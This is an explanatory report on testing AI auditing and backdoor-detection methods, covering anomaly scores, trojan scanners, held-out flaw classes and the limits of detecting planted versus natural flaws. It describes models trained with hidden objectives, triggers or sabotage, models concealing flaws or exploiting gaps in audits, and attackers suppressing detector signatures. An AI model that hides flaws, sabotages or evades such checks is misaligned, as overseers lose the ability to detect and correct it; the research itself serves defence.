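Many of the lie-detecting probes failed on new lies because they had been trained on only a few kinds. An anomaly detector avoids this problem in principle, because it is trained only on normal cases and should not favor any kind of flaw. Every flaw class would then be held out, and the transfer loss would be zero.

This argument holds only if the builders used no known flaws in any part of their work, including choosing settings. The flaw must also look unusual in the features the detector measures, which nobody can check in advance for an unknown flaw.

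### Distance from the normal average

A common score measures how far a model's internal activity on one input lies from its average on normal inputs. Let h be the list of activation values at some layer, μ the average of h over normal inputs, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and which values rise and fall together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

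For a single value, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several values, a departure from the average counts for more in directions where normal activity varies little.

For example, a layer might have only two values, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. If normal activity follows a bell curve, a threshold of 2.45 flags 5% of normal inputs.

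| Effect of the trigger | Activation | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises one value and lowers the other | (2, −2) | 6.3 | Flagged |
| Raises both values | (2, 2) | 2.1 | Missed |

In both cases, each value is two standard deviations from its average. The first combination is very rare because the two values normally rise together, while the second looks like a fairly ordinary input. If a trigger affects only a later layer, h does not change, so no threshold will detect the trigger.

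### How known anomalies get in

Someone has to choose the detector's layer, features and threshold. The obvious way is to try several options on known anomalies, but those anomalies then become a development class. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests the distance score at several layers of models that sometimes answer questions by a faulty rule. On one arithmetic task, the AUC for a Llama model averaged 0.87 across layers and reached 1.00 at the best layer, but an auditor without flawed examples would not know which layer was best. Combining the scores from all layers avoids that choice and still gave an AUC of 0.96.

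Labeled anomalies have a more direct influence. Builders often add a few to the training data when they have them, and Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, examined how this affects the detection of other kinds. They compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions that also learned from one labeled class of anomaly, and gave both the same target false positive rate. They then calculated, for each class of anomaly,

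relative scoring bias = recall with labeled anomalies − recall without them

where recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags.

In one experiment with pictures of clothing, tops were the normal class and shirts the labeled anomaly. The labeled examples raised recall for shirts and for similar classes such as pullovers, but recall for dissimilar classes such as boots stayed about the same or fell significantly. The effect was stronger in data on the misuse of cellular radio frequencies. Labeled examples of one type of misuse raised recall for that type and a close variant from almost zero to over 93%, but lowered it by more than 50% for two other types.

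The harm depended on how closely the labeled anomalies resembled normal data. When Ye and colleagues labeled sneakers instead of shirts, recall rose to 0.8 or more for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and barely changed for other classes. They suggest that anomalies close to normal data cause a large change in the scoring, which affects other classes unevenly. Labeling both shirts and sneakers improved recall for most classes but lowered it for trousers in all three mixtures they tried. Hidden behaviors in language models are often subtle by design, so labeled examples of them may cause the same kind of harm as the labeled shirts did.

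*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar effect with colored digits, where red digits and the digit one counted as normal. A classifier that learned from blue anomalies alone had an AUC of 0.75 on anomalies of all colors, compared with 0.98 for a version without labeled anomalies.

Checking a detector for this bias takes many anomalies. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the number of test cases needed to guarantee an error of at most ε grows roughly as 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies among the cases. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the required number rises about a hundredfold.

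### Attacks that were absent from training

Researchers in network security tested detectors on held-out classes long before anyone audited language models. In 1998, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored an evaluation of programs that detect attacks on computer networks. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the test. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the network traffic of an Air Force base and launched attacks on the simulated network. Six research groups received seven weeks of data with labeled attacks, then ran their systems on two unlabeled weeks that also contained attack types absent from the first seven. The 1999 contest with 14 new attack types, mentioned earlier, used a processed subset of this data.

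With 10 false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of old attacks, depending on the category. They detected fewer than 25% of new attacks in two of the four categories: attacks that disable a service, and attacks that give an outsider access to a machine. In the other two, network scans and attacks that give an ordinary user full control, new attacks were about as easy to detect as old ones. These new attacks left traces similar to those of old ones, such as a command line with full privileges.

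Most of these systems relied on handwritten rules or on patterns learned from known attacks, so their failures aren't evidence against anomaly detection. The only anomaly detector learned the normal sequences of events in a machine's audit records. It found all 22 attacks that gave a user full control of one type of machine, with slightly more than 10 false alarms a day. Two rule-based systems found 77% and 91% of these attacks with less than one false alarm a day. But the rule-based systems also had little trouble detecting new attacks in this category, so the result is weak evidence that anomaly detection generalizes better.

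The 1999 evaluation put more emphasis on new attacks. Two of the three training weeks contained no attacks, to help developers train anomaly detectors, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*. In *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues selected the best system in each category and found that detection averaged 72% for old attacks and 19% for new ones, again at 10 false alarms a day.

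At least part of this drop was transfer loss. The evaluation included attacks on Windows NT machines for the first time, and the systems missed many of them. A later analysis found that rules written for the specific attacks could detect all but two types, with far fewer than 10 false alarms a day.

Other misses illustrate the second premise. Some systems missed an attack that corrupts a network's address records because they did not monitor the protocol the attack used. *PHAD* (Mahoney and Chan, 2001) describes an anomaly detector that learns the normal range of 33 fields in network packet headers. After training on seven days without attacks, it detected 72 of 201 attacks (36%) in the 1999 data, at 10 false alarms a day. It detected all but three of the attack types that exploited protocols it examined, and most of its misses involved traffic it could not read.

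Some detections may also have had the wrong cause. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server and found signs of artifacts in the simulation. If a header field varies too little in simulated traffic, for example, an attack can stand out just because it has a value that is common in real traffic. After Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the data, five anomaly detectors found fewer attacks, but their detections had more plausible causes.

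In *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks*, Mahoney reports that his best system detected 75% of novel attacks by unauthorized users after training only on attack-free traffic. He calls this result misleading because his algorithms are sensitive to the artifacts. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh criticizes both evaluations and says the organizers published relatively little about how they validated their data. This is a particular problem for anomaly detectors because they respond to any difference between attacks and background traffic, including accidental ones.

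### A signature for any trojan

For neural networks, one approach is to look for a trace that every trojan leaves. In 2024, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, presented a method called TRODO that relies on such a trace. They argue that a classifier that learns a trigger also acquires "blind spots", where it confidently assigns a label to images unlike its normal training data. TRODO takes unfamiliar images, such as heavily distorted photographs, and searches for a small change to each that raises the classifier's confidence as far as possible:

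signature = average of (confidence after the change − confidence before)

The classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any label, and a larger rise in confidence suggests a trojan. Unlike most forms of trigger inversion, the search does not assume a particular trigger shape or target label.

TRODO uses a clean classifier to set both the permitted size of the change and the threshold, so it needs no trojaned models. With ten labels, the clean classifier's confidence in an unfamiliar image starts at about 0.1. The permitted size is the smallest that raises its average confidence in such images to 0.5.

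Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on eight kinds of attack, including patches, warps and color changes. Its average accuracy was 90.7% when the trigger always led to one label and 87.5% when the wrong label depended on the original one. The best competing methods reached 79.3% and 76.1%, respectively. Adversarial training, which had caused trouble for Edraki and colleagues' detector, reduced TRODO's accuracy by less than four points.

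These averages could still hide a failure on one kind of attack. Each test set had 160 clean models and 20 models for each of eight attacks. An accuracy of 90.7% on these 320 models means about 30 errors, enough to miss every model with one of the attacks. TRODO also did worse on TrojAI's image rounds, where about half the models were clean. Its accuracy was between 77% and 86% in five rounds and 61.3% in the sixth.

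Accuracy also depends on the choice of unfamiliar images. For classifiers of handwritten digits, it was 94.6% with pictures of clothing and 70.9% with one collection of photographs. An auditor can reasonably choose images that resemble the target model's training data, since this requires no flawed models. Choosing the collection that gives the highest accuracy on the eight attacks would turn those attacks into development classes.

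An attacker who knows the signature can also try to suppress it. When the researchers trained trojaned models to show a smaller rise in confidence, accuracy on attacks with several target labels fell from 87.5% to 75.9%. They also prove, but only for two simple kinds of model, that sensitivity to small changes grows at least in proportion to the share of poisoned data multiplied by the size of the trigger. This guarantee is weak when the trigger is faint and appears in few training examples.

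### Unusual internal processes

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags a model's answer if the internal activity that produced it is unusual, even if the answer looks fine. The auditor doesn't have to understand that activity or guess what might trigger it.

To test this, Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model and a Llama model to answer questions in two ways. If the prompt contained "Alice" or one of 15 similar names, the model answered as well as it could. If it contained "Bob" or a name from a second group of 16, the model used a faulty rule. The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to distinguish the two groups on harder questions with new names.

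An earlier version of the test had only one name in each group, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without "Alice". When the researchers added more names, the distance score did worse on most tasks, often much worse. This suggests that the earlier detectors had responded partly to the name instead of the faulty reasoning.

In the new version, the distance score had an average AUC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements reached only 0.64 for Mistral, so labeled examples of a related error were less useful here than normal data alone. But the results varied greatly between tasks. The table shows the detectors' average and best AUC on four tasks where both models had learned the faulty rule.

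| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

A builder who had tried these detectors only on arithmetic would have badly misjudged how they perform on sentiment. The best figures are also biased upward, because the researchers picked the best detector for each task after scoring them all. Detection was generally harder when the faulty rule had less effect on the model's answers, but this doesn't explain the sentiment result, since the effect there was strong.

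Using several detectors may not help much, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUC of the distance score correlated at 0.97 with that of a method that compares each input with its nearest normal neighbors, and at 0.99 with that of a method that counts internal features never active on normal inputs. The correlation was only 0.60 with a method that estimates how much each part of the model affects the answer. That method sometimes did modestly better than chance where the distance score did no better than chance, but simply combining the two kinds of detector brought no improvement.

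Normal inputs can change too. In a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The best detector had an AUC of only 0.64 for Mistral on this task, and the researchers suspect that the shift may have contributed. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar cannot distinguish a new kind of legitimate question from a flaw.

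The highest average for Mistral, 0.94, came from a method that also analyzed the unlabeled test data. Like the entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge's final round, it could adapt to the new class before classifying it. Johnston and colleagues treat this as a separate setting, suited to gradual improvement. The method would not help an auditor who has to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs. They conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

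### What is possible without knowing the attacker

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can work against every attacker unless the number of possible training examples is small. In its setup, an attacker either leaves a training set of N examples alone or replaces a share of it with examples from another distribution. The detector receives the whole training set and an exact description of the clean distribution, and must decide which happened. An auditor with only the trained model and some clean data has less information, so the limit applies to that auditor too.

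The theorem assumes that the two distributions are very different. Their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, must be at least 1 − β, where β can be close to zero. The detector's error rate must be at most α for every pair of distributions that meets this condition. This is possible only if

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α)))

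where |X| is the number of possible training examples. If |X| is infinite, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 50%, which is the same as guessing.

Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all possibilities, and the attacker draws only from a secret 0.1% of them. The two distributions hardly overlap, but each of the attacker's examples looks ordinary. The only clue is that some examples repeat sooner than they would in clean data, and repeats become likely only when N approaches the square root of the size of the secret set.

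Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum N for several datasets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | about 2 million | at least 10 |
| Heart disease records | about 3 × 10¹³ | at least 10⁵ |
| Adult census records | about 7 × 10²¹ | at least 10⁹ |
| Black-and-white digits | about 10²³⁶ | at least 10¹¹⁶ |

A second theorem gives a condition under which detection is certain to be possible:

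α > 2|X| · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

where γ is the share of examples that the attacker replaces. With 100 possible examples, a tenth of the training set replaced and the same α and β as before, about 3.8 million training examples are enough.

The first theorem shows only that every detector has some attack it cannot reliably detect. A detector may still detect the attacks that people commonly use, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors work in specific scenarios. Their definition of an attack also includes any sufficiently different training data, whether or not it makes the model misbehave, so some of the undetectable attacks could be harmless.

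But the researchers also construct a harmful attack. Their example detector reduces each training example to a single number and tests whether the numbers follow the clean distribution. An attacker who knows how the detector calculates the number can flip an example's label and shift its other values so that the distribution of the numbers stays the same. In a demonstration with 150 examples and a replacement rate of 50%, the test detected no anomaly, although the altered data changed how the classifier separated the two labels. In a related result, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to show that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

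Restricting the possible attacks can make detection feasible again. Pichler and colleagues show this for sets of attacks where a detector can learn from clean data alone to recognize unfamiliar data almost as well as possible. With enough clean data, a detector that receives the training set then does nearly as well as one that also has exact descriptions of both distributions. The builders of an anomaly detector impose this kind of restriction when they choose its features, so they can list changes it cannot detect, such as those confined to a later layer or an unmonitored protocol. Testers can include some of these changes among the held-out classes.

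## Whether held-out planted flaws can stand in for unknown real ones

Nobody can run a test on flaws that nobody knows about. Held-out classes are supposed to take their place, and the argument for using them has four premises:

1. Real flaws may be of kinds that nobody has planted.
2. A method can exploit features peculiar to the kinds of flaw its builders tuned it on.
3. Tests on new instances of those kinds cannot reveal this.
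4. Performance on held-out classes is an estimate of performance on unknown ones.

Ordinary tests are not enough, for the reasons given in the first three premises. Held-out classes solve this problem only if the fourth premise is also true, and it is much harder to defend.

### Why tests on familiar kinds of flaw fall short

A developer might object that unfamiliar kinds of flaw are not the main concern, because most of the failures it fears are of known kinds, such as sabotage or flattery, and it can plant examples of each. In describing their introspection adapters, Shenoy and colleagues similarly suggest that developers worried about particular classes of failure can include those classes in the adapter's training and expect it to detect related behaviors very well. For such a developer, testing on new instances of those classes would be enough.

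But no list of failures is complete. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an OpenAI post, argues that some failures will inevitably appear only in real use, however much a developer tests beforehand. A known kind of failure can also arise in a new way. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a developer who fine-tunes a customer-support model on ordinary conversations and wonders whether it now refuses fewer harmful requests. If flaws are classified by behavior, trigger and insertion method, an accidental flaw is new in at least its insertion method, which no researcher designed, even if every developer already lists its behavior.

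A different objection to the second premise is that an auditing method can rely on a feature of planted flaws without harm if real flaws have the same feature. For example, an attacker who fine-tunes a public model on a few hundred harmful examples may well leave the same traces as a researcher who does so.

Some of the features that have helped auditors come from the way researchers build test models. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four teams in Anthropic's blind exercise identified the hidden objective. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, the interpretability tools that succeeded in this exercise did so by helping the auditor trace the model's odd behavior to the training data behind it. An accidental flaw may have no such data. *How to train your model organism* reports a similar problem with models that have a planted gender or race bias. The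 more readily a model disclosed its bias, the better an auditor without access to its internals did, with a correlation of 0.79. A high score in such a test may therefore reflect only how readily the models disclosed their biases.

Tests on new instances cannot expose this kind of dependence. If every development flaw leaves the same trace and a method detects only that trace, new flaws from the same procedure will have it too, and the score will stay high. Builders can foresee a method's failures without a test only if the method makes an explicit assumption. From the formula for trigger inversion, for example, they can see that a search for a small patch can't produce a warp. But an adapter or a meta-classifier learns its own features, which its builders can't identify just by inspecting it. Goel and colleagues' topic adapter was nearly perfect on 100 new topics but nearly useless on news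 headlines, and the first result gave no sign of this failure.

### A proposal to score auditing tools on standard testbeds

A public debate about the fourth premise began in August 2025. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposed that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on a standard set of test models. Marks, who works at Anthropic, compared auditing with fields such as neural network architecture design, where everybody agrees on a measure of progress. Without such a measure, newcomers to alignment research don't know what to work on, and a few prominent people largely decide which approaches are promising. Agents make a measure practical because researchers can have them repeat an audit many times, with and without a tool, while human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

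Marks cautioned that the Anthropic team had used the same model to develop its agents and to evaluate them, because only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits existed at the time. Marks also warned of a "huge risk" of producing techniques that work only, or much better, on planted flaws, and therefore suggested tests on flaws that had arisen naturally, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on tasks or the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Audit findings would be checked against the problems that came to light after release. That list omits any problems nobody noticed, and a newer investigator agent's training data may include descriptions of these cases.

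In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo strongly disagreed. Ngo argued that great science develops new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones, whereas a benchmark fixes the concepts in advance. The bigger an advance, the harder it is to specify beforehand which problems it should solve. Ngo doubted, for example, that anyone could have predicted which puzzles in biology Darwin's theory would answer. Ngo also argued that a bad measure is worse than none because it leads people astray.

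Marks agreed with Ngo about bad measures but replied that the post proposed one particular measure, and that Ngo had not shown what was wrong with it. Solving a problem that nobody else can is a good way to prove an insight. Ngo's objection is strongest against using test scores to steer a whole field, and weaker against using them to check a tool invented for other reasons. But it does apply to held-out classes, because whoever withholds a class must first describe it in existing terms, so the test can't include a flaw that nobody has the concepts to describe.

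Fabien Roger raised a more practical doubt in the same discussion, expecting a technique's success rate to be close to either 0% or 100% on any one planted model and to differ massively between models. Success might then consist of many tricks, each covering part of the space of flaws. If Roger is right, results on a few held-out classes are weak evidence about the next one. If the true detection rate for each class is either 0% or 100%, and the average is 50%, the standard deviation between classes is 50 percentage points, and an average over eight classes has a standard error of about 18 points. In AuditBench, the chat-only agent's success rate also differed greatly between behaviors, though less extremely than Roger expects.

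The remedy is to build more classes, which takes time. Marks estimated that the model with 52 errors took 8 to 12 person-months to build, about 30% of which probably went into getting training on synthetic documents to work. A model of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 person-months. At that rate, the 29 classes needed to show that a method detects at least 90% of such classes would take 44 to 87 person-months, compared with 232 to 348 at the original rate. A shared production process like AuditBench's reduces the work per model, but it also gives all the flaws a common origin that a method can exploit.

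### How held-out classes differ from unknown ones

Even a large number of classes would not be a random sample of what can go wrong. The people who choose held-out classes read the same papers as the people who build auditing methods, and often they are the same people. The effect of this can be written as

detection rate on real classes = s × p + (1 − s) × r

where s is the share of real flaw classes that resemble something researchers would think to plant, p is the detection rate on those, and r is the rate on all others. A held-out test estimates p. If a method finds all eight held-out classes, p is probably at least 69%. But if s is one half and r is zero, the overall rate could be as low as 34%. Further held-out classes would make the estimate of p more precise without providing any information about s or r.

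Researchers can try to increase s by getting their flaw classes from other people. The Trojan Detection Challenge took its new insertion method from competitors who wanted to defeat existing detectors, and user reports can supply failures that researchers did not imagine. Nobody can measure how much this helps. Still, p is closer to the quantity an auditor needs than a score on the development classes is.

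Planted flaws are also unusually narrow and explicit. Researchers need an answer key, so they prefer a behavior they can describe in one sentence. A real flaw may be a slight change in many situations, with no single description and fewer of the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. Marks also notes that unusual training made the model with 52 errors less coherent than a realistic model, and that many of its training documents more or less stated what was wrong with it. An auditor who got the model to repeat one of these documents would have understood most of the problem immediately. *your model organisms might be fried* warns that planting a flaw can damage a model in unrelated ways and make it less like anything a company would release.

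Some of these differences can make planted flaws harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to conceal the planted behaviors, but an accidental flaw, such as a habit of flattering users, usually comes without such training. A held-out test with heavily concealed flaws could therefore underestimate how well a method finds accidental ones.

A model that deliberately hides a flaw poses a different problem because, like an attacker, it may choose a class that the method misses. Even a method that detects nine of ten flaw classes would catch nothing if the model knew which class it missed and kept its flaws to that class. In the discussion of Marks's post, Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern was that test models would differ too much from the most worrying cases. Current systems are generally bad at concealing secret aims, which makes tests of their behavior very powerful, but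 Greenblatt does not expect such tests to work on the systems that matter most.

A model can exploit a gap in the tests only if it has information about what they miss and can adjust its behavior to take advantage. This is hard, although a model trained on published benchmarks and their results would have some of this information. Researchers can approximate this threat by having one team design flaws to evade another team's methods, as in the sandbagging contest. The result of such a contest is a better guide to this threat than an average over held-out classes.

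### Existing tools on flaws that nobody planted

Some studies avoid the problem of representativeness by applying methods developed on planted flaws to flaws that researchers did not plant.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary downloaded models for "natural backdoors", which are fixed changes to an input that reliably cause a wrong answer even though nobody poisoned the training data. Inserting the word "tomatoes" made one model misclassify 90% of film reviews. A patch covering 0.9% of a photograph made an image classifier assign one wrong label 94% of the time. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 natural backdoors, all of the patch type, while the researchers' own detectors found 315 of several types.

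These scanners search only for patches, so their low counts don't show that natural backdoors are harder to find than planted ones. A test of STRIP, the detector that lays an incoming image over others, provides better evidence. STRIP had worked well on planted triggers, but when Tao and colleagues tried it on natural triggers that alter a limited number of pixels, it let through at least 20% of the altered images for 17 of 20 models. Unlike a planted patch, a natural trigger consists of features the model has learned for ordinary use, so it blends with the features of the other image. In this case, the flaw's origin seems to have mattered even though the type of trigger was familiar.

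To learn whether detectors that are good at finding planted trojans are also good at finding natural ones, Reese and colleagues at TrojAI looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged as trojaned. Across nine rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. They tended to have had more adversarial training, and in one text round half of them came from a single dataset of grocery reviews. But the researchers could not tell whether these models had real weaknesses or were just hard for detectors to classify.

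They then optimized small patches on the traffic signs in the program's last image-classification round. Planted triggers worked almost every time, but no patch worked on more than 80% of images unless it had rediscovered a planted trigger. The researchers concluded that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" from natural weaknesses. Natural patches may have been weaker here than in Tao and colleagues' study because many of the TrojAI models had been hardened against such attacks. The program left for future work the original question of whether success on planted trojans correlates with success on natural ones. Its study of "natural trojans" in language models doesn't settle this, because the models it examined had planted triggers.

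Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned language models that people had published, often for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured how each model's answers to 1,523 harmful requests differed from the base model's. They then trained introspection adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. The training used nine categories, such as violence and cyberattacks, and held out four: financial harm, sexual content, copyright and political persuasion. The table compares the adapters' accuracy, in percent, with that of always giving the most common answer from the training data. The modified adapter processes the effect of fine-tuning separately from the base model's activity.

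| Test | Base model | Most common answer | Standard adapter | Modified adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen | 64.6 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| New models, familiar categories | Gemma | 53.7 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen | 43.7 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Familiar models, new categories | Gemma | 45.0 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| New models, new categories | Qwen | 48.4 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
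| New models, new categories | Gemma | 51.0 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

When both the model and the category were new, the standard adapter did no better than a constant answer. Its good results on new categories in familiar models may be misleading, because a model that has become riskier in one category has probably become riskier in others, and the adapter could succeed by recognizing the model. These adapters were trained on the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning, so the study does not test whether success on planted flaws carries over to natural ones. It does show that natural changes are hard to report, even for an adapter trained on them.

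*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) provides a more direct comparison. The researchers studied Qwen models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, which indicates that they have the knowledge. The models' developers trained this censorship in deliberately, but not to test auditors. The researchers tuned each elicitation technique on 10 questions, tested it on 90 others, and counted the known facts in the answers.

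Techniques that had worked on planted flaws had mixed success:

- Having the model continue plain text, without the markers of a conversation, was among the best techniques. AuditBench's best tool uses the same idea.
- Having the model write the user's messages, which had revealed one of AuditBench's hardest behaviors, made the answers less honest than asking directly.
- Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features and had helped to uncover planted objectives, gave no clear benefit.
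- Fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects raised the share of facts that the smaller model revealed over ten answers from 26% to 73%.

The comparison is limited because Casademunt and colleagues already knew which subjects the models censored and wanted the missing facts, whereas an AuditBench agent has to discover the hidden behavior. A technique could fail at one task and still be useful for the other. But a builder who chose tools only by their success on planted secrets would have kept at least one that was counterproductive on the censored models.

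Companies have also used such tools in real audits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report that methods from Anthropic's blind exercise informed its later audits of production models. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate internal activity into written explanations, improved an agent's results on a planted objective. Anthropic also used them in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic supported these findings with other methods. A tool validated on a planted flaw can therefore help find something nobody planted, but we can't tell from a real audit how often the tool misses such things, because there is no complete list of what it should have found.

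*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) draws a conclusion about real models from models with planted flaws. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The researchers infer that Anthropic's audit would probably detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage the company. Limiting the claim to overt sabotage makes the inference much safer, because the three models had not been trained to conceal what they did. But the samples were small, and with no false alarms on two benign models, the false positive rate could still be as high as 78%.

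### Why a failure is more conclusive than a success

If a team claims that its method detects flaws of any class, missing one held-out class refutes the claim, provided that the flaw is really in the model and that a method built with examples of the class can find it. Detecting the held-out class does not prove the claim, because a method that detects only some classes might also have passed.

How much a success should count depends on how likely a narrow method is to pass. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of being general, meaning it detects 90% of new flaw classes. The table shows how one result changes that chance.

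| Chance that a narrow method detects the held-out class | Chance that the method is general, after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 11% |
| 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% |

Success on a held-out class is strong evidence that an auditing method generalizes if the class is very different from the development flaws, but almost no evidence if it resembles them. A convincing test would therefore use the class on which testers most expect the method to fail.

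A method that misses a held-out planted flaw is not fully general, but it may still work on real flaws if the planted one was unlike any of them. Repeated successes can be strong evidence that a method handles every kind of flaw researchers think to plant. They cannot show whether it also handles kinds nobody has thought of, because a method that misses those would pass the same tests.
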